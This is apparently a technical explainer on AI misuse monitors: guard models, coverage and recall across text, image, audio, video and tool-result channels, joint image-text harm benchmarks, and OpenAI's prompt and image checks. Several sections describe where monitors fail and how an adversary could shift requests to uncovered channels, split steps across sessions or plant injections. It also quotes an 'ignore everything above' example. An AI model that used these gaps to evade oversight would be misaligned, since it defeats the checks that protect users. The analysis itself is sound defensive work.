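# Harmful content that passes AI misuse monitors in images, files, retrieved documents and tool outputs

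## What a misuse monitor reads and what it can miss

A misuse monitor is the system an AI developer runs around a deployed model to catch people who use it for harm, such as by seeking help with a weapon or producing scam emails in bulk. It works while the model is in use, whereas safety training and most testing happen before release. Guard models, which are separate and often smaller AI models, label content as safe or unsafe. Fixed rules handle simple cases, and account checks and human reviewers handle patterns that build up over time.

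Most misuse monitoring was developed for chat, where a person and a model exchanged typed messages and the monitor read both sides. Models now also take in photographs, recordings, long files and search results. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software, read web pages and program output that no user has looked at. Each of these routes is a channel, and a monitor that does well on one channel may do badly on another or not read it at all.

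### One request from start to finish

Suppose a graduate student asks a chat assistant why her cell cultures keep dying. The question is harmless, but it goes through most of the monitoring system's checks because it is about biology.

Classifiers first read the question and sort it by subject or type of harm. For example, *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that prompts to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 pass through classifiers that flag cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects. Anthropic can pass a flagged question to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of blocking it. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complains that this happens to a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions. Anthropic can also add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that guides the model through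 a conversation. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives suspected spam and malware as examples of when it adds them.

The model then reads the question and may refuse it. Developers train refusals into the model, so it can refuse even with no monitor running, but this layer can also fail while the monitor works. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, describes such a failure in an OpenAI model. An early variant with the biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests on a test about evading biological screening. Variants with the full production safeguards refused the task throughout, so a tester with access only to the finished product would not have seen the problem. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request on its own.

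If the model answers the student, an output check reads the reply. It also needs the question, because "yes, about two hours" can't be judged alone. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the documentation for its guard model Llama Guard 4, tells developers to supply both when they check a reply, and to leave the reply out when they check the user's message. An input check stops a bad request before the model answers, while an output check lets the model try to handle the request safely and blocks the reply only if it doesn't.

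OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tiers of checks. A fast classifier scans every conversation for biological and chemical risk and for cybersecurity. It sends whatever it flags to a slower reasoning model, which decides where the reply falls in a list of threats and blocks high-risk replies. The student's question would probably trigger the classifier and then pass the reasoning model's check.

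Account review comes last, sometimes long after the conversation. OpenAI may send an account that crosses a risk threshold to deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review. Its responses range from extra monitoring to a ban. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together, which can expose an influence operation whose individual posts all look ordinary. This kind of review needs stored records, and Mowshowitz notes that users of Fable 5 must accept 30 days of data retention.

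### Counting hits and misses

Four measures describe how well any of these checks works. *Recall* is the share of harmful items that a monitor flags among those it reads. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the monitor wrongly flags. *F1* combines precision and recall in a single figure, their harmonic mean, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

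$$F_1 = 100 \times \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, so a monitor can't earn a good F1 by flagging everything.

The model card reproduced in Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B* gives Llama Guard 4 a recall of 69%, a false-positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61 on replies in English. If 100 out of 100,000 replies were harmful (an invented figure), the guard model would flag 69 of them and about 11,000 harmless ones, so its precision would be below 1%. Precision may be higher in practice, since everyday traffic is probably easier to classify than a test set. Still, the number of false positives explains why a developer would start with a check that takes little compute and run a second, more careful one only on the replies it flags. Harmful replies that the first check misses never reach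 the second, so the pair can't have a higher recall than the first check alone.

Safeguards that catch more harmful requests also tend to block more harmless ones. OpenAI's system card includes a SecureBio test of the full set of safeguards, counting both refusals and blocks. GPT-6 Astra refused or blocked 82.9% of the requests it should have, compared with 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused or blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

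### From prompts and replies to eight channels

Meta's first Llama Guard, from December 2023, illustrates why early guard models read only a prompt or a reply. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) aimed to improve on existing moderation tools, several of which came from moderating online comments. None of those tools distinguished what a user asks from what a model answers. The team trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to read a conversation alongside a list of six forbidden categories, then print "safe", or "unsafe" with the category. The instruction had two versions, one for judging the "User" messages and one for judging the "Agent" messages.

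The training data limited the monitor further. Inan and colleagues started from conversations that Anthropic had collected and kept only the first human message of each. An internal Llama model wrote new replies, and Meta's in-house red team (staff who probe models for weaknesses) labelled the results. This produced 13,997 pairs of prompt and reply, three quarters of which were used for training. All the pairs were in English, and inputs were at most 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words.

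The guard model did that job well on Meta's own test set, scoring 0.945 on prompts and 0.953 on replies, compared with 0.764 and 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation service. These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between precision and recall at every possible threshold, and a perfect score is 1. But the format had room for only two speakers, the user and the AI. If a developer pasted a web page into the user's turn, the guard model would treat the page's text as the user's own words.

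Models have since gained many more ways to take in and put out content:

| Channel | Who supplies the content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | The user | A question in a chat window |
| Image | The user, or a page that an agent opens | A photograph of a label |
| Audio | The user, or whoever made the recording | A spoken question |
| File | The user, though often somebody else wrote it | A 200-page PDF |
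| Retrieved document | Usually a third party | A search result |
| Tool call | The model | A request to an email program to send a message |
| Tool result | An outside program or website | The text of a web page |
| Generated image | The model | A poster |

Guard models have also come to cover more kinds of input, with some delay. Meta tuned Llama Guard 3 for search and code-running tools, according to the *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card, and the version described in *Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision* accepts an image together with text. The software company ServiceNow went further by training the guard model in *AprielGuard* (2025) on about 328,000 synthetic samples of up to 32,000 tokens, which include agents' work with tool calls and execution records. However, Llama Guard 4 still recognises only two roles, user and assistant.

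### A hostile user and a hostile stranger

Two kinds of people can exploit a channel that the monitor covers badly. A user who wants something forbidden can put the request where the monitor doesn't check. A third party can plant instructions in a web page, email or file and wait for an innocent user's agent to read them, which is usually called indirect prompt injection. OpenAI contrasts this with "direct" injection, in which users themselves try to override the instructions of the developer or of OpenAI. A hostile user may use direct injection, or may make the request without trying to override any instructions.

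When the user is hostile, a monitor has to find forbidden content in what the user sends or receives. An attack planted by a third party, though, may look harmless. "Forward this invoice to the accounts department" is an ordinary instruction from the user but an attack if it comes from a web page, so the monitor needs information about where the text came from. *AprielGuard* scores harm and manipulation separately, and one of its examples of manipulative but harmless text is an order to ignore everything above and reply with a greeting.

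The model itself has become better at resisting instructions planted by a stranger. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a stranger who can plant many pages gets many tries. If the tries were independent, a 0.21% failure rate would give the stranger about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries.

### Three causes of a miss

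The simplest reason a monitor misses harmful content is that it never receives it. A monitor's *coverage* is the share of a channel that it reads, and this can depend on which programming interface a customer uses. OpenAI runs a second monitor on GPT-6 Astra that looks for the model acting outside its user's wishes. OpenAI excludes the Chat Completions interface from this monitor because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. Misuse monitors can have similar gaps. Anthropic, for instance, checks images that users upload to its own products against databases of known child sexual abuse material, using hashes, which are short digital fingerprints.

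A monitor can also miss content that arrives in a form it can't judge. Hash matching compares a picture's fingerprint with those in a database, so it can't identify a new picture. Guard models can judge new content, but they miss more in some forms than in others. Llama Guard 4's recall is 69% on English text, 43% across seven other languages and 41% on prompts with a single image. The test sets differ, so form may not account for the whole gap, but a developer who read only the English figure would badly overestimate how well the model handles other languages and images.

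Lastly, a monitor may read every word and still lack the context that makes the content harmful. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that guardrails rely on harm being visible in individual prompts or responses, while an agent can do damage through a series of harmless-looking actions. OpenAI's threat model includes a similar case, in which a user spreads permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools. A monitor can't always reconnect such steps. Some requests to OpenAI's Responses interface have no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor for misbehaving models reads each request but can't connect them into a trace, the full ordered record of an agent's work.

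These causes need largely different remedies. More training data won't help a classifier catch a web page it never receives, and connecting a new channel helps little if the guard model can't interpret its content. Missing context is the hardest cause to spot in test results. When steps are harmful only in combination, a guard model that labels each one "safe" gets a perfect score on a test of single items.

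### The detection rate, and why an average misleads

Coverage and recall combine into a detection rate, the share of all harmful attempts that the monitor catches:

$$D = \sum_{c} s_c \times v_c \times r_c$$

For each channel *c*, *s* is that channel's share of harmful attempts, *v* is coverage and *r* is recall. The sum runs over all channels.

In an invented example, 90% of harmful attempts arrive in typed text, 5% in images and 5% in tool results. The monitor reads all the typed text and catches 95% of the attempts in it. It reads none of the images. It reads all the tool results but catches only 40% of the attempts in them.

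| Channel | Share of attempts | Coverage | Recall | Contribution to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 90% | 100% | 0.95 | 85.5% |
| Images | 5% | 0% | – | 0% |
| Tool results | 5% | 100% | 0.40 | 2.0% |
| **Total** | 100% | | | **87.5%** |

The 87.5% detection rate depends on which channels people used for their requests last month, and that mix is the only term in the formula that the adversary controls. With the same monitor, D falls to 40% if every attempt moves to tool results and to zero if every attempt moves to images. For an adversary who knows the system and can move freely between channels, the relevant number is the lowest product of coverage and recall in any channel.

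The average, D, is also a poor basis for choosing what to fix, because it favors improving the text classifier over reading images. Raising recall on typed text from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts D to 91.1% but leaves the worst case at zero. Reading every image with a recall of only 0.40 lifts D less, to 89.5%, but raises the worst case from zero to 40%.

Each channel's share of attempts is also hard to measure. An operator who counts only flagged attempts finds none in images, because the monitor never reads them. By that count, typed text makes up about 98% of attempts and the estimate of D is about 94%, well above the true value, because the attempts in images are left out. OpenAI partly guards against this by testing its misuse monitor on cases from its investigations team and synthetic examples of behaviour it hasn't yet observed in production, as well as on live traffic.

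Switching to an unfamiliar channel to avoid a monitor takes some skill and repeated attempts, and many people who misuse a chatbot will just type. The model's own refusals matter more than this obstacle, because the model reads the image or file that the monitor skipped. An output check can also catch the forbidden answer if it comes back as text. These layers help most when they fail on different inputs, and OpenAI says it trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for that reason.

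Serious harm may also take many exchanges. OpenAI expects that somebody seeking a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so it worries less about a single bad reply. In the invented example, a user who needs five exchanges through tool results would escape detection in all five about 8% of the time if each were independent. They wouldn't be fully independent, because a trick that works once will often work again. Through images, which the monitor doesn't cover, the same user would escape every time, however many exchanges it took, and no flag would prompt an account review.

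Account bans restrain a hostile user but do almost nothing to a stranger who attacks someone else's session, because the account belongs to the victim. The effort an attack requires is also becoming less of a barrier to both. Zhuo and colleagues point out that attackers who automate their work can tolerate constant failure because a few successes make up for it, and that people running open-weight models on their own machines can avoid monitors entirely.

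## Images and text that are harmful only together

A monitor can judge a user's text and picture correctly when it looks at them separately, and still miss harm that appears only in the combination. This is *joint harm*, a simple case of harm missed for lack of context. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a large test of joint harm built by researchers at Apple, gives the example of a rooftop photograph with the sentence "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Rooftop photographs are ordinary, and the sentence could come from someone planning a parachute jump. Together they suggest that the writer is thinking about suicide. In the paper's illustration, a model replies that it's good to try new things.

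### How Apple built the test

VLSU (Vision Language Safety Understanding) has 8,187 image-text pairs covering 15 categories of harm, including self-harm, fraud and weapons. Each pair has separate labels of safe, borderline or unsafe for the image alone, the text alone and the combination. Borderline content, such as a history lesson about genocide, touches on a harmful subject without promoting harm, and the researchers think a model should help with it.

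Three labels with three possible values allow 27 combinations. Some can't occur in practice, because a pair with clearly unsafe text can't be safe as a whole. The researchers ended up with 17 and write each as three letters, for the image, the text and the pair. The rooftop example is S-S-U, meaning a safe image and safe text that form an unsafe pair.

To make the pairs, the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro suggest image subjects, such as "rooftop of high-rise building", and searched for matching pictures among 3.6 billion images from the public web. Gemini then wrote a text to go with each picture. The team used GPT-4o's grades to choose a balanced set of 10,000 pairs for people to label. In most cases three trained annotators judged the text and the pair, and one of the researchers labelled the images.

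Few of the pairs resemble the rooftop example. The paper lists 126 comparisons between annotators for S-S-U, which suggests there are only about 40 such pairs. Annotators agreed in 82.5% of those comparisons, compared with 64.5% for pairs of a safe image and unsafe text, so people don't seem to find joint harm especially ambiguous.

### What the models got right and wrong

Palaskar and colleagues asked 17 models to label the pairs and broke down the results by combination for five of them. Accuracy was about 90% when the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe, so either part alone was enough to label the pair correctly. It was only about 20% to 55% when the image and text were each safe but unsafe together (S-S-U). There were only about 40 S-S-U pairs, so each of these figures could be off by 12 to 15 points, but even the top of the range is far below 90%.

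The models had to choose one of three labels, so a model that labeled the rooftop pair borderline got no credit. A monitor that sent borderline cases to a human reviewer would have caught that pair. The newest models in the test came out in 2025, and today's may do better.

When the team merged the borderline and safe labels and scored all the pairs together, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did best of the models, with an F1 of 74.6. The human annotators scored 91.

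Joint harm looks much easier to detect on MSTS, an older test of 400 image-text pairs that are harmful only in combination. The open-weight model GLM-4.1V recognised 99.5% of them as unsafe. But every pair in MSTS is unsafe, so a model can score 100% by calling everything unsafe, and a high recall means little without a false-positive rate. On VLSU, which includes harmless pairs, GLM-4.1V had the lowest accuracy of the 17 models, 40.8%. Haiku 4.5 caught only 49.5% of the MSTS pairs but tied for the best F1 on VLSU.

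The paper also reports that in 34% of a model's mistakes on image-text pairs, the same model had labelled both the image alone and the text alone correctly. These mistakes come from all 17 combinations, so they include harmless pairs that the model called unsafe. The 34% is a share of mistakes, so the share of all pairs is smaller. If a model labels 65% of pairs correctly, which is about the best result with three labels, 34% of its mistakes would be about 12% of all pairs. In the other 66% of mistakes, the model had misjudged the image, the text or both, and better reading of each part would help with many of those.

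### Why two perfect checks can't find joint harm

Suppose a developer runs one classifier on the text and another on the image, and blocks the message if either finds something unsafe. Improving the classifiers won't help with the rooftop pair, because "safe" is the correct answer for both parts. The table puts the same photograph and sentence into other pairs, which are invented:

| | Photograph of a rooftop | Photograph of a skydiver |
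|---|---|---|
| "I've always wondered what falling feels like" | Possible suicidal intent | Harmless |
| "How long did it take to get up there?" | Harmless | Harmless |

No rule for combining the two answers can separate the first pair from the other three. If *A(t)* is the text classifier's label and *B(i)* is the image classifier's label, the monitor's decision is some function *h* of those labels. For all four pairs,

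$$h(A(t), B(i)) = h(\text{safe}, \text{safe})$$

A monitor that checks images and text separately must flag either every pair whose image and text are each safe alone, or none of them. Among such pairs in VLSU, unsafe pairs account for less than 2% of the annotators' comparisons, and the share in ordinary traffic is probably much lower. A monitor that flagged every such pair would have a precision below 2% and would block nearly every harmless photograph.

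At least one part of the monitor therefore has to receive the text and the image together. If none does, a check on the model's reply can sometimes catch the harm. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks for the steps that a person "like the one shown" would take, and the model begins to explain a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone secretly intercepts communications. The reply includes the attack's name, so a text classifier could catch it. In the rooftop example, the reply's wording is harmless too, so a text classifier that read both the question and the reply would find only a remark about falling and some encouragement to try new things.

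### What captions and extracted text leave out

A developer who already has a good text classifier may prefer to convert the image to text and add that text to the user's message. The classifier can then check both parts together, but it can't use any information lost in the conversion.

A caption includes only some of what an image shows. "A city skyline at dusk" and "the view straight down from the edge of a roof" could describe the same photograph, but only the second would alert anyone to the danger. A captioning program that doesn't receive the user's sentence has no basis for choosing the second. Software that extracts text from images is even less useful here, because the rooftop photograph contains no writing.

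Extracting text from images is still worthwhile. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models on harmful requests in which the image carried most of the harm. The models gave harmful replies to 21% of requests with a plain picture, 35% of those with an image of written words and 40% of those with an image combining the two. A text classifier could use the words extracted from the two kinds of image that led to the most harmful replies, though it would gain nothing from plain pictures, which have no words to extract.

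Memes are harder for guard models because the meaning depends on how the words relate to the picture. A guard also has to know which groups people commonly insult in that way. *SingGuard* (2026) compares guard models on six kinds of image. Hateful memes were the hardest for every model, with no F1 above 87.

Palaskar and colleagues tested something close to captioning. They told five models to describe the image, summarise the text, consider the two together and then choose a label. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 45.8 to 54.4 and a small Qwen model's from 42.3 to 51.4, while the scores of the three stronger models rose or fell by a point or less. The models could still see the image, so the experiment doesn't measure what is lost when a caption replaces it. But the results suggest that writing a description first is a weak remedy even when the model can still see the image.

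### Catching more harm by refusing more of everything

A model could also catch more harmful combinations of images and text by treating all requests as more likely to be harmful. Palaskar and colleagues measured the downside of this by giving two models VLSU's requests under two instructions, one stressing harmlessness and the other helpfulness. GPT-4o classified each reply as a refusal or not.

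| Model | Instruction | Safe requests refused | Borderline requests refused | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Harmless | 34.7% | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 | Helpful | 4.6% | 10.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Harmless | 12.9% | 23.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Helpful | 22.7% | 30.7% | 57.5% |

The helpful instruction cut Gemini's refusals of borderline requests by 52 points and its refusals of unsafe requests by 37 points. The first change is a large improvement for a student who photographs a page of a chemistry textbook and asks what the mixtures could create. But with the instruction, Gemini also answered almost half of the unsafe requests.

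Qwen did worse on every measure under the helpful instruction, refusing more harmless requests and fewer harmful ones. So developers can't assume a fixed trade-off between refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones. Changing the instruction changes which requests the model refuses, but doesn't necessarily make it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The models showed the same weakness when they labelled pairs. They tended to call a safe or borderline pair unsafe if either part looked unsafe by itself, so they often mislabelled a historical photograph of violence paired with a neutral question. These models also miss harmful pairs whose parts look ordinary.

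### How far newer guard models close the gap

The models in the VLSU test are general-purpose assistants. A developer would more likely use a guard model trained for the job, and those have improved a great deal on images that users send. (Pictures that a model generates need their own checks.)

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained guard models on 1.5 million examples, which include images alone, images with a request, and images with a request and a reply. The models place each example on a five-level scale rather than labeling it only safe or unsafe, and a further step converts this into a risk score from 0 to 100. Developers can then choose the score at which the system blocks content.

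In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 181,000 samples of text, images, video and audio to train a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They first trained it on worked explanations from larger models, then used reinforcement learning on cases where its answers were inconsistent. Because a monitor has to read every message, shorter outputs are useful, so they also penalised long explanations, but only when the verdict was right. This cut the average output from about 280 tokens to 177 without reducing accuracy.

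The table compares these guards with Llama Guard 4 and an earlier reasoning guard. The first score column gives the average F1 on the five tests of user inputs that Wang and colleagues ran. The second gives the F1 that Zhu and colleagues report on HoliSafe, a set of 4,031 image-text pairs.

| Guard model | Five input tests | HoliSafe |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAtlas Guard 8B | 80.6 | – |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | – | 92.6 |
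| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 42.3 | 36.5 |

Llama Guard 4 is far behind on both, though its score depends heavily on the set-up. On VLGuard, a test used in both papers, it scored 63.9 in one and 40.7 in the other.

These scores provide much less evidence about joint harm. VLGuard contains no S-S-U pairs under Palaskar and colleagues' classification, and another of the five input tests, from the LLaVAGuard project, uses images without text. HoliSafe does contain joint harm. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes its five combinations of safe and unsafe parts. In one of them, two safe parts make an unsafe pair, and in three others the image, the text or both are already unsafe. The score of 92.6 covers all five combinations, so it doesn't show how many of the joint pairs the guard caught. It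 is still more convincing than GuardReasoner-Omni's four other image results, because the training data drew on the same sources as those tests but not on HoliSafe.

The way Wang and colleagues labelled their data may also make their new guard more likely to miss joint harm. Three existing guard models, including Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, judged each request, and the team combined their answers into the five levels. Qwen3Guard reads only text, so it can't detect joint harm in a request with an image. If all three models called a rooftop-style request safe, it went into the training data with the safest label, and the new guard was trained to repeat their mistake. Human reviewers found 94.3% of a 4,500-item sample correct, but joint harm could still account for a large share of the errors if few items in the sample involved it.

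### Speech and video

Many systems handle speech by transcribing it and giving the transcript to a text classifier. Zhu and colleagues object that a transcript leaves out tone of voice, urgency and background sounds. "I know where you live" could be a friendly remark to a new neighbour or a threat, and the transcript would be the same. They didn't directly compare transcripts with recordings, so the size of the loss is unknown.

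GuardReasoner-Omni listens to the recording itself, and its larger version averages an F1 of 86.0 on five audio tests. The paper doesn't report recall, but F1 sets a lower limit on it. Precision can't be higher than 100%, so

$$\text{recall} \geq \frac{F_1}{200 - F_1}$$

and an F1 of 86 means an average recall of at least 75%.

The guard's scores varied widely around that average. It scored 100 or almost 100 on two of the tests. One was a spoken version of AdvBench, whose requests would look just as harmful in writing. On MuTox, a multilingual collection for detecting toxic speech, it scored only 45.4, although its training data included material from MuTox. Recall there could be as low as 29%. A fifth test, from Nvidia, has exactly as many items as the written test Aegis 2.0 and appears to be a spoken version of it. The guard scored 86.5 on the written test and 80.3 on the spoken one, so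 hearing a request instead of reading it may lower the score by a few points even when the harm is in the words.

A guard that accepts only still images has to check a video by sampling frames. Zhu and colleagues took 16 evenly spaced frames from each video and counted the video as harmful if the guard flagged any of them. This method can miss a short event between two sampled frames. It also loses the order of events, which matters when every frame looks harmless but the sequence shows someone assembling a weapon.

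Llama Guard 4 did very badly on frames sampled from video, with an F1 of 8.2 on UCF-Crime, a set of surveillance videos, and 19.0 on XD-Violence. Sampling can't be the main reason, because GuardReasoner-VL 7B also worked from sampled frames and scored 76.1 and 86.3. GuardReasoner-Omni, which takes video directly, reached 89.9 and 95.9, though part of that lead may come from training on data from the same two sources. Most of Llama Guard 4's shortfall seems to lie in how it judges pictures. Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness with still images, where Llama Guard 4 scored 18.3 on the LLaVAGuard test.

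Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model that also takes video directly, did even worse. It scored zero on UCF-Crime when the researchers used it as a guard, so a monitor built on it would process all the video in that test and catch none of the harm.

Joint harm can also involve sound and video, which newer work has started to address. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a guard that accepts any mixture of text, images, video and audio and explains each verdict. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their data consist mainly of single inputs and pairs. A message that combines speech, a picture and text would be largely new to the guard. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for guards of this kind, prompts them to look for risks within each input and risks that arise between inputs.

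### Safe replies from models that missed the point

A model can also appear safe because it didn't understand what the user wanted. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Side Effects of Being Smart*. They gave 19 models 2,676 requests, each with two to four images, and used a classifier to judge the replies. A model could recognize the harmful purpose of a request only by working out how its images and text related.

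GPT-5.1 had the lowest rate of harmful replies, at 15%, and GLM-4.1V had the highest, at 88%. LLaVA-1.5, an older and weaker model designed for single images, had a rate of 46%, well below that of most of the newer open-weight models.

The researchers then had another model, DeepSeek-R1, sort the safe replies by what had made them safe. Of LLaVA-1.5's safe replies, 46.5% were misunderstandings, in which the model missed the harmful purpose and gave an irrelevant answer. Only 1.8% were refusals that correctly identified the harm, so the model correctly refused less than 1% of all the requests. Most of the rest were vague or evasive. For GPT-5.1, 87% of the safe replies were correct refusals and 0.6% were misunderstandings.

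As a model's understanding improves, it can therefore become more dangerous before it becomes safer. Misunderstandings accounted for 21% of safe replies from Kimi-VL's standard version and 10% from its reasoning version, but harmful replies rose from 75% to 78% of cases. GPT-5.1 shows that a strong model can avoid this.

The percentages probably overstate the danger of ordinary use. While building the test, the team tried each request on a small Qwen model and kept revising those that failed to draw a harmful reply, so the final set favors requests that draw one. This bias has less effect on the comparison between kinds of safe reply.

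A monitor can fail when its guard model understands less than the model it protects. The guard could label a harmful request safe because it doesn't understand it, while the main model understands the request and answers. Upgrading the main model can widen this gap even if the guard stays the same. A test that records only the guard's verdicts won't show whether the guard understood the requests it labeled safe.

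### The same requests in ten languages

Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages. Their benchmark has 100,440 harmful image-text pairs in ten languages. Most of the harm is in the image for about half the pairs and in the text for the rest. They compared English and Chinese, for which models have the most training data, with the other eight languages.

Overall, the 11 open-weight models gave harmful replies to 39.3% of requests in English and Chinese and 40.0% in the other languages. The difference is small because two opposite effects partly offset each other. The models gave harmful replies more often in the other languages when the harm was in the text (47.9% against 44.1%), but more often in English and Chinese when it was in the image (34.4% against 31.7%).

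The researchers argue that safety training covers English and Chinese better, which helps when the harmful request is in plain words. When the harm is in an image, the model has to read the image and connect it with the question, which models do less well in other languages. In one of their examples, a model gave a harmful answer to an English request about malware. Given the Arabic version, it misread the image and answered a different question, so its reply counted as safe.

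Three generations of Qwen models fit this explanation. The figures are the percentage of requests that drew a harmful reply:

| Model family | Harm in image: English and Chinese | Harm in image: other languages | Harm in text: English and Chinese | Harm in text: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 43.6 | 35.9 | 67.8 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 37.8 | 37.4 | 49.7 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 26.4 | 29.8 | 23.8 | 35.7 |

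When the harm was in the image, the other languages looked almost 8 points safer in the oldest model family but were 3 points less safe in the newest. The early advantage may have come from models misreading the images, in which case it would disappear as they learned to read them. When the harm was in the text, safety improved with every generation in all the languages, but the gap between the two language groups grew from 2.5 points to 12.

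These are replies from models, so they don't measure what a monitor would catch. A low rate of harmful replies in a language such as Norwegian isn't a reason for an operator to monitor that language less closely, since Shi and colleagues suspect that the low rate reflects trouble following instructions. VLSU's text is all in English, so it can't show whether joint harm follows the same pattern.

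## ChatGPT Images 2.0: checking the prompt and checking the picture

A model can also output harmful content as a picture. An image generator that has learned chemistry and can write legibly could draw a labelled diagram of instructions that a monitor would block as text. A monitor that reads only text would miss the diagram. OpenAI's image models have combined knowledge with legible writing since at least March 2025, when *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) described a generator that could reliably put text into images and use everything GPT-4o had learned.

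A developer can check for harm in the prompt, the finished picture or both. OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) gives separate results for a prompt check and an image check on the same harmful pictures, so readers can work out how much each check adds.

### Three chances to stop a picture

Suppose somebody uploads a photograph of a neighbour and asks ChatGPT to place him in a riot. Text classifiers check the request before generation begins and refuse it if they flag it as violating OpenAI's policies. If the request passes, a multimodal reasoning model checks all the text and images being sent to the generator, including the uploaded photograph, and blocks generation if any of them violates policy. The same model then checks the finished picture and can withhold it from the user.

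When a harmless-looking request produces a harmful picture, only the final check, on the picture itself, can catch it. But the picture may not show what makes it harmful. For example, a fabricated photograph of a private person at a riot looks like any other news photograph, and the user's words may be the only sign that it is fake and shows a real person.

The April card does not specify whether the reasoning model judges the request and the uploaded photograph together, which it would have to do to catch harm that arises only from the combination. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), which covers the next version, lists a combined analysis of uploaded images and prompts, aimed at malicious edits.

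### What each check caught

OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts meant to produce pictures that violate its policies on violence, sexual content and other subjects. It sent them all to the image generator, including those the prompt check would normally have stopped, so both checks were measured on the same pictures. An AI grader judged each picture ten times, and a picture counted as violating if the consensus was that it broke policy. OpenAI then worked out which of the violating pictures each check would have caught.

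OpenAI ran the test in two modes. In instant mode, the model immediately draws what the user asks for. In thinking mode, it first reasons about the request and can search the web and use other tools. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates*, thinking mode can produce up to eight images at once, and OpenAI offers it only to paying users. Thinking mode produced so few violating pictures on the first run that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to get a usable number.

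| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Prompt check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Image check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| At least one check caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The percentages below the second row are shares of the violating pictures, so they are recall figures. The two checks' totals add up to more than the combined total because many pictures triggered both. In instant mode, the overlap is

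$$529 + 598 - 658 = 469$$

That leaves 60 pictures that only the prompt check caught and 129 that only the image check caught. In thinking mode, both checks caught 173, the prompt check alone caught 49 and the image check alone caught 184.

In thinking mode, the prompt check caught less than half of the violating pictures, but adding it to the image check raised recall by 10.6 points, compared with 8.8 points in instant mode. The gain depends on how many violating pictures the prompt check catches that the image check misses, and the prompt check's own recall is a poor predictor of that.

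If the two checks failed independently, the share of pictures missed by both would be the product of their miss rates. In thinking mode, the prompt check missed 52.2% and the image check missed 23.1%, so both would miss about 12.0%, or 56 pictures. They actually missed 58. In instant mode, the same calculation gives 20 pictures and the actual number was 27, a difference that may be due to chance. The checks therefore seem to have mostly separate weaknesses.

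All these figures depend on the grader. A violating picture that the grader marked as harmless isn't counted in the 685 or the 464. If the grader and the image check miss the same kinds of violating pictures, true recall is lower than the table shows.

### Why recall was lower in thinking mode

Combined recall was almost nine points lower in thinking mode, a difference too large to be explained by chance. This may be because more of the content arises after the prompt. For example, if a user asked for a poster about an event and the model found the harmful details in a web search, the prompt check would have nothing harmful to detect.

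Or safety training may have removed the easy cases. OpenAI trained the thinking model on what it calls safe completions, in which the model turns a harmful request into a safe picture. Blatant requests are probably the easiest for both the model and the monitor to recognise. If the model makes those safe, the violating pictures that remain will be harder to catch, and recall will fall even if the monitor is as good as before.

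OpenAI credits safe completions for the smaller number of violating pictures but doesn't explicitly explain the lower recall. Its figures better fit the explanation that the remaining violations are harder to detect than the explanation that the violating content merely arose later. The image check examines the finished picture, so content arising later should not have reduced its recall, which fell by about ten points.

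Scaling the thinking-mode results down to 3,112 pictures makes the pattern clearer:

| Caught by | Instant mode | Thinking mode, scaled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 469 | 78 | −83% |
| Prompt check only | 60 | 22 | −63% |
| Image check only | 129 | 82 | −36% |
| Neither check | 27 | 26 | −4% |
| **All violating pictures** | **685** | **208** | **−70%** |

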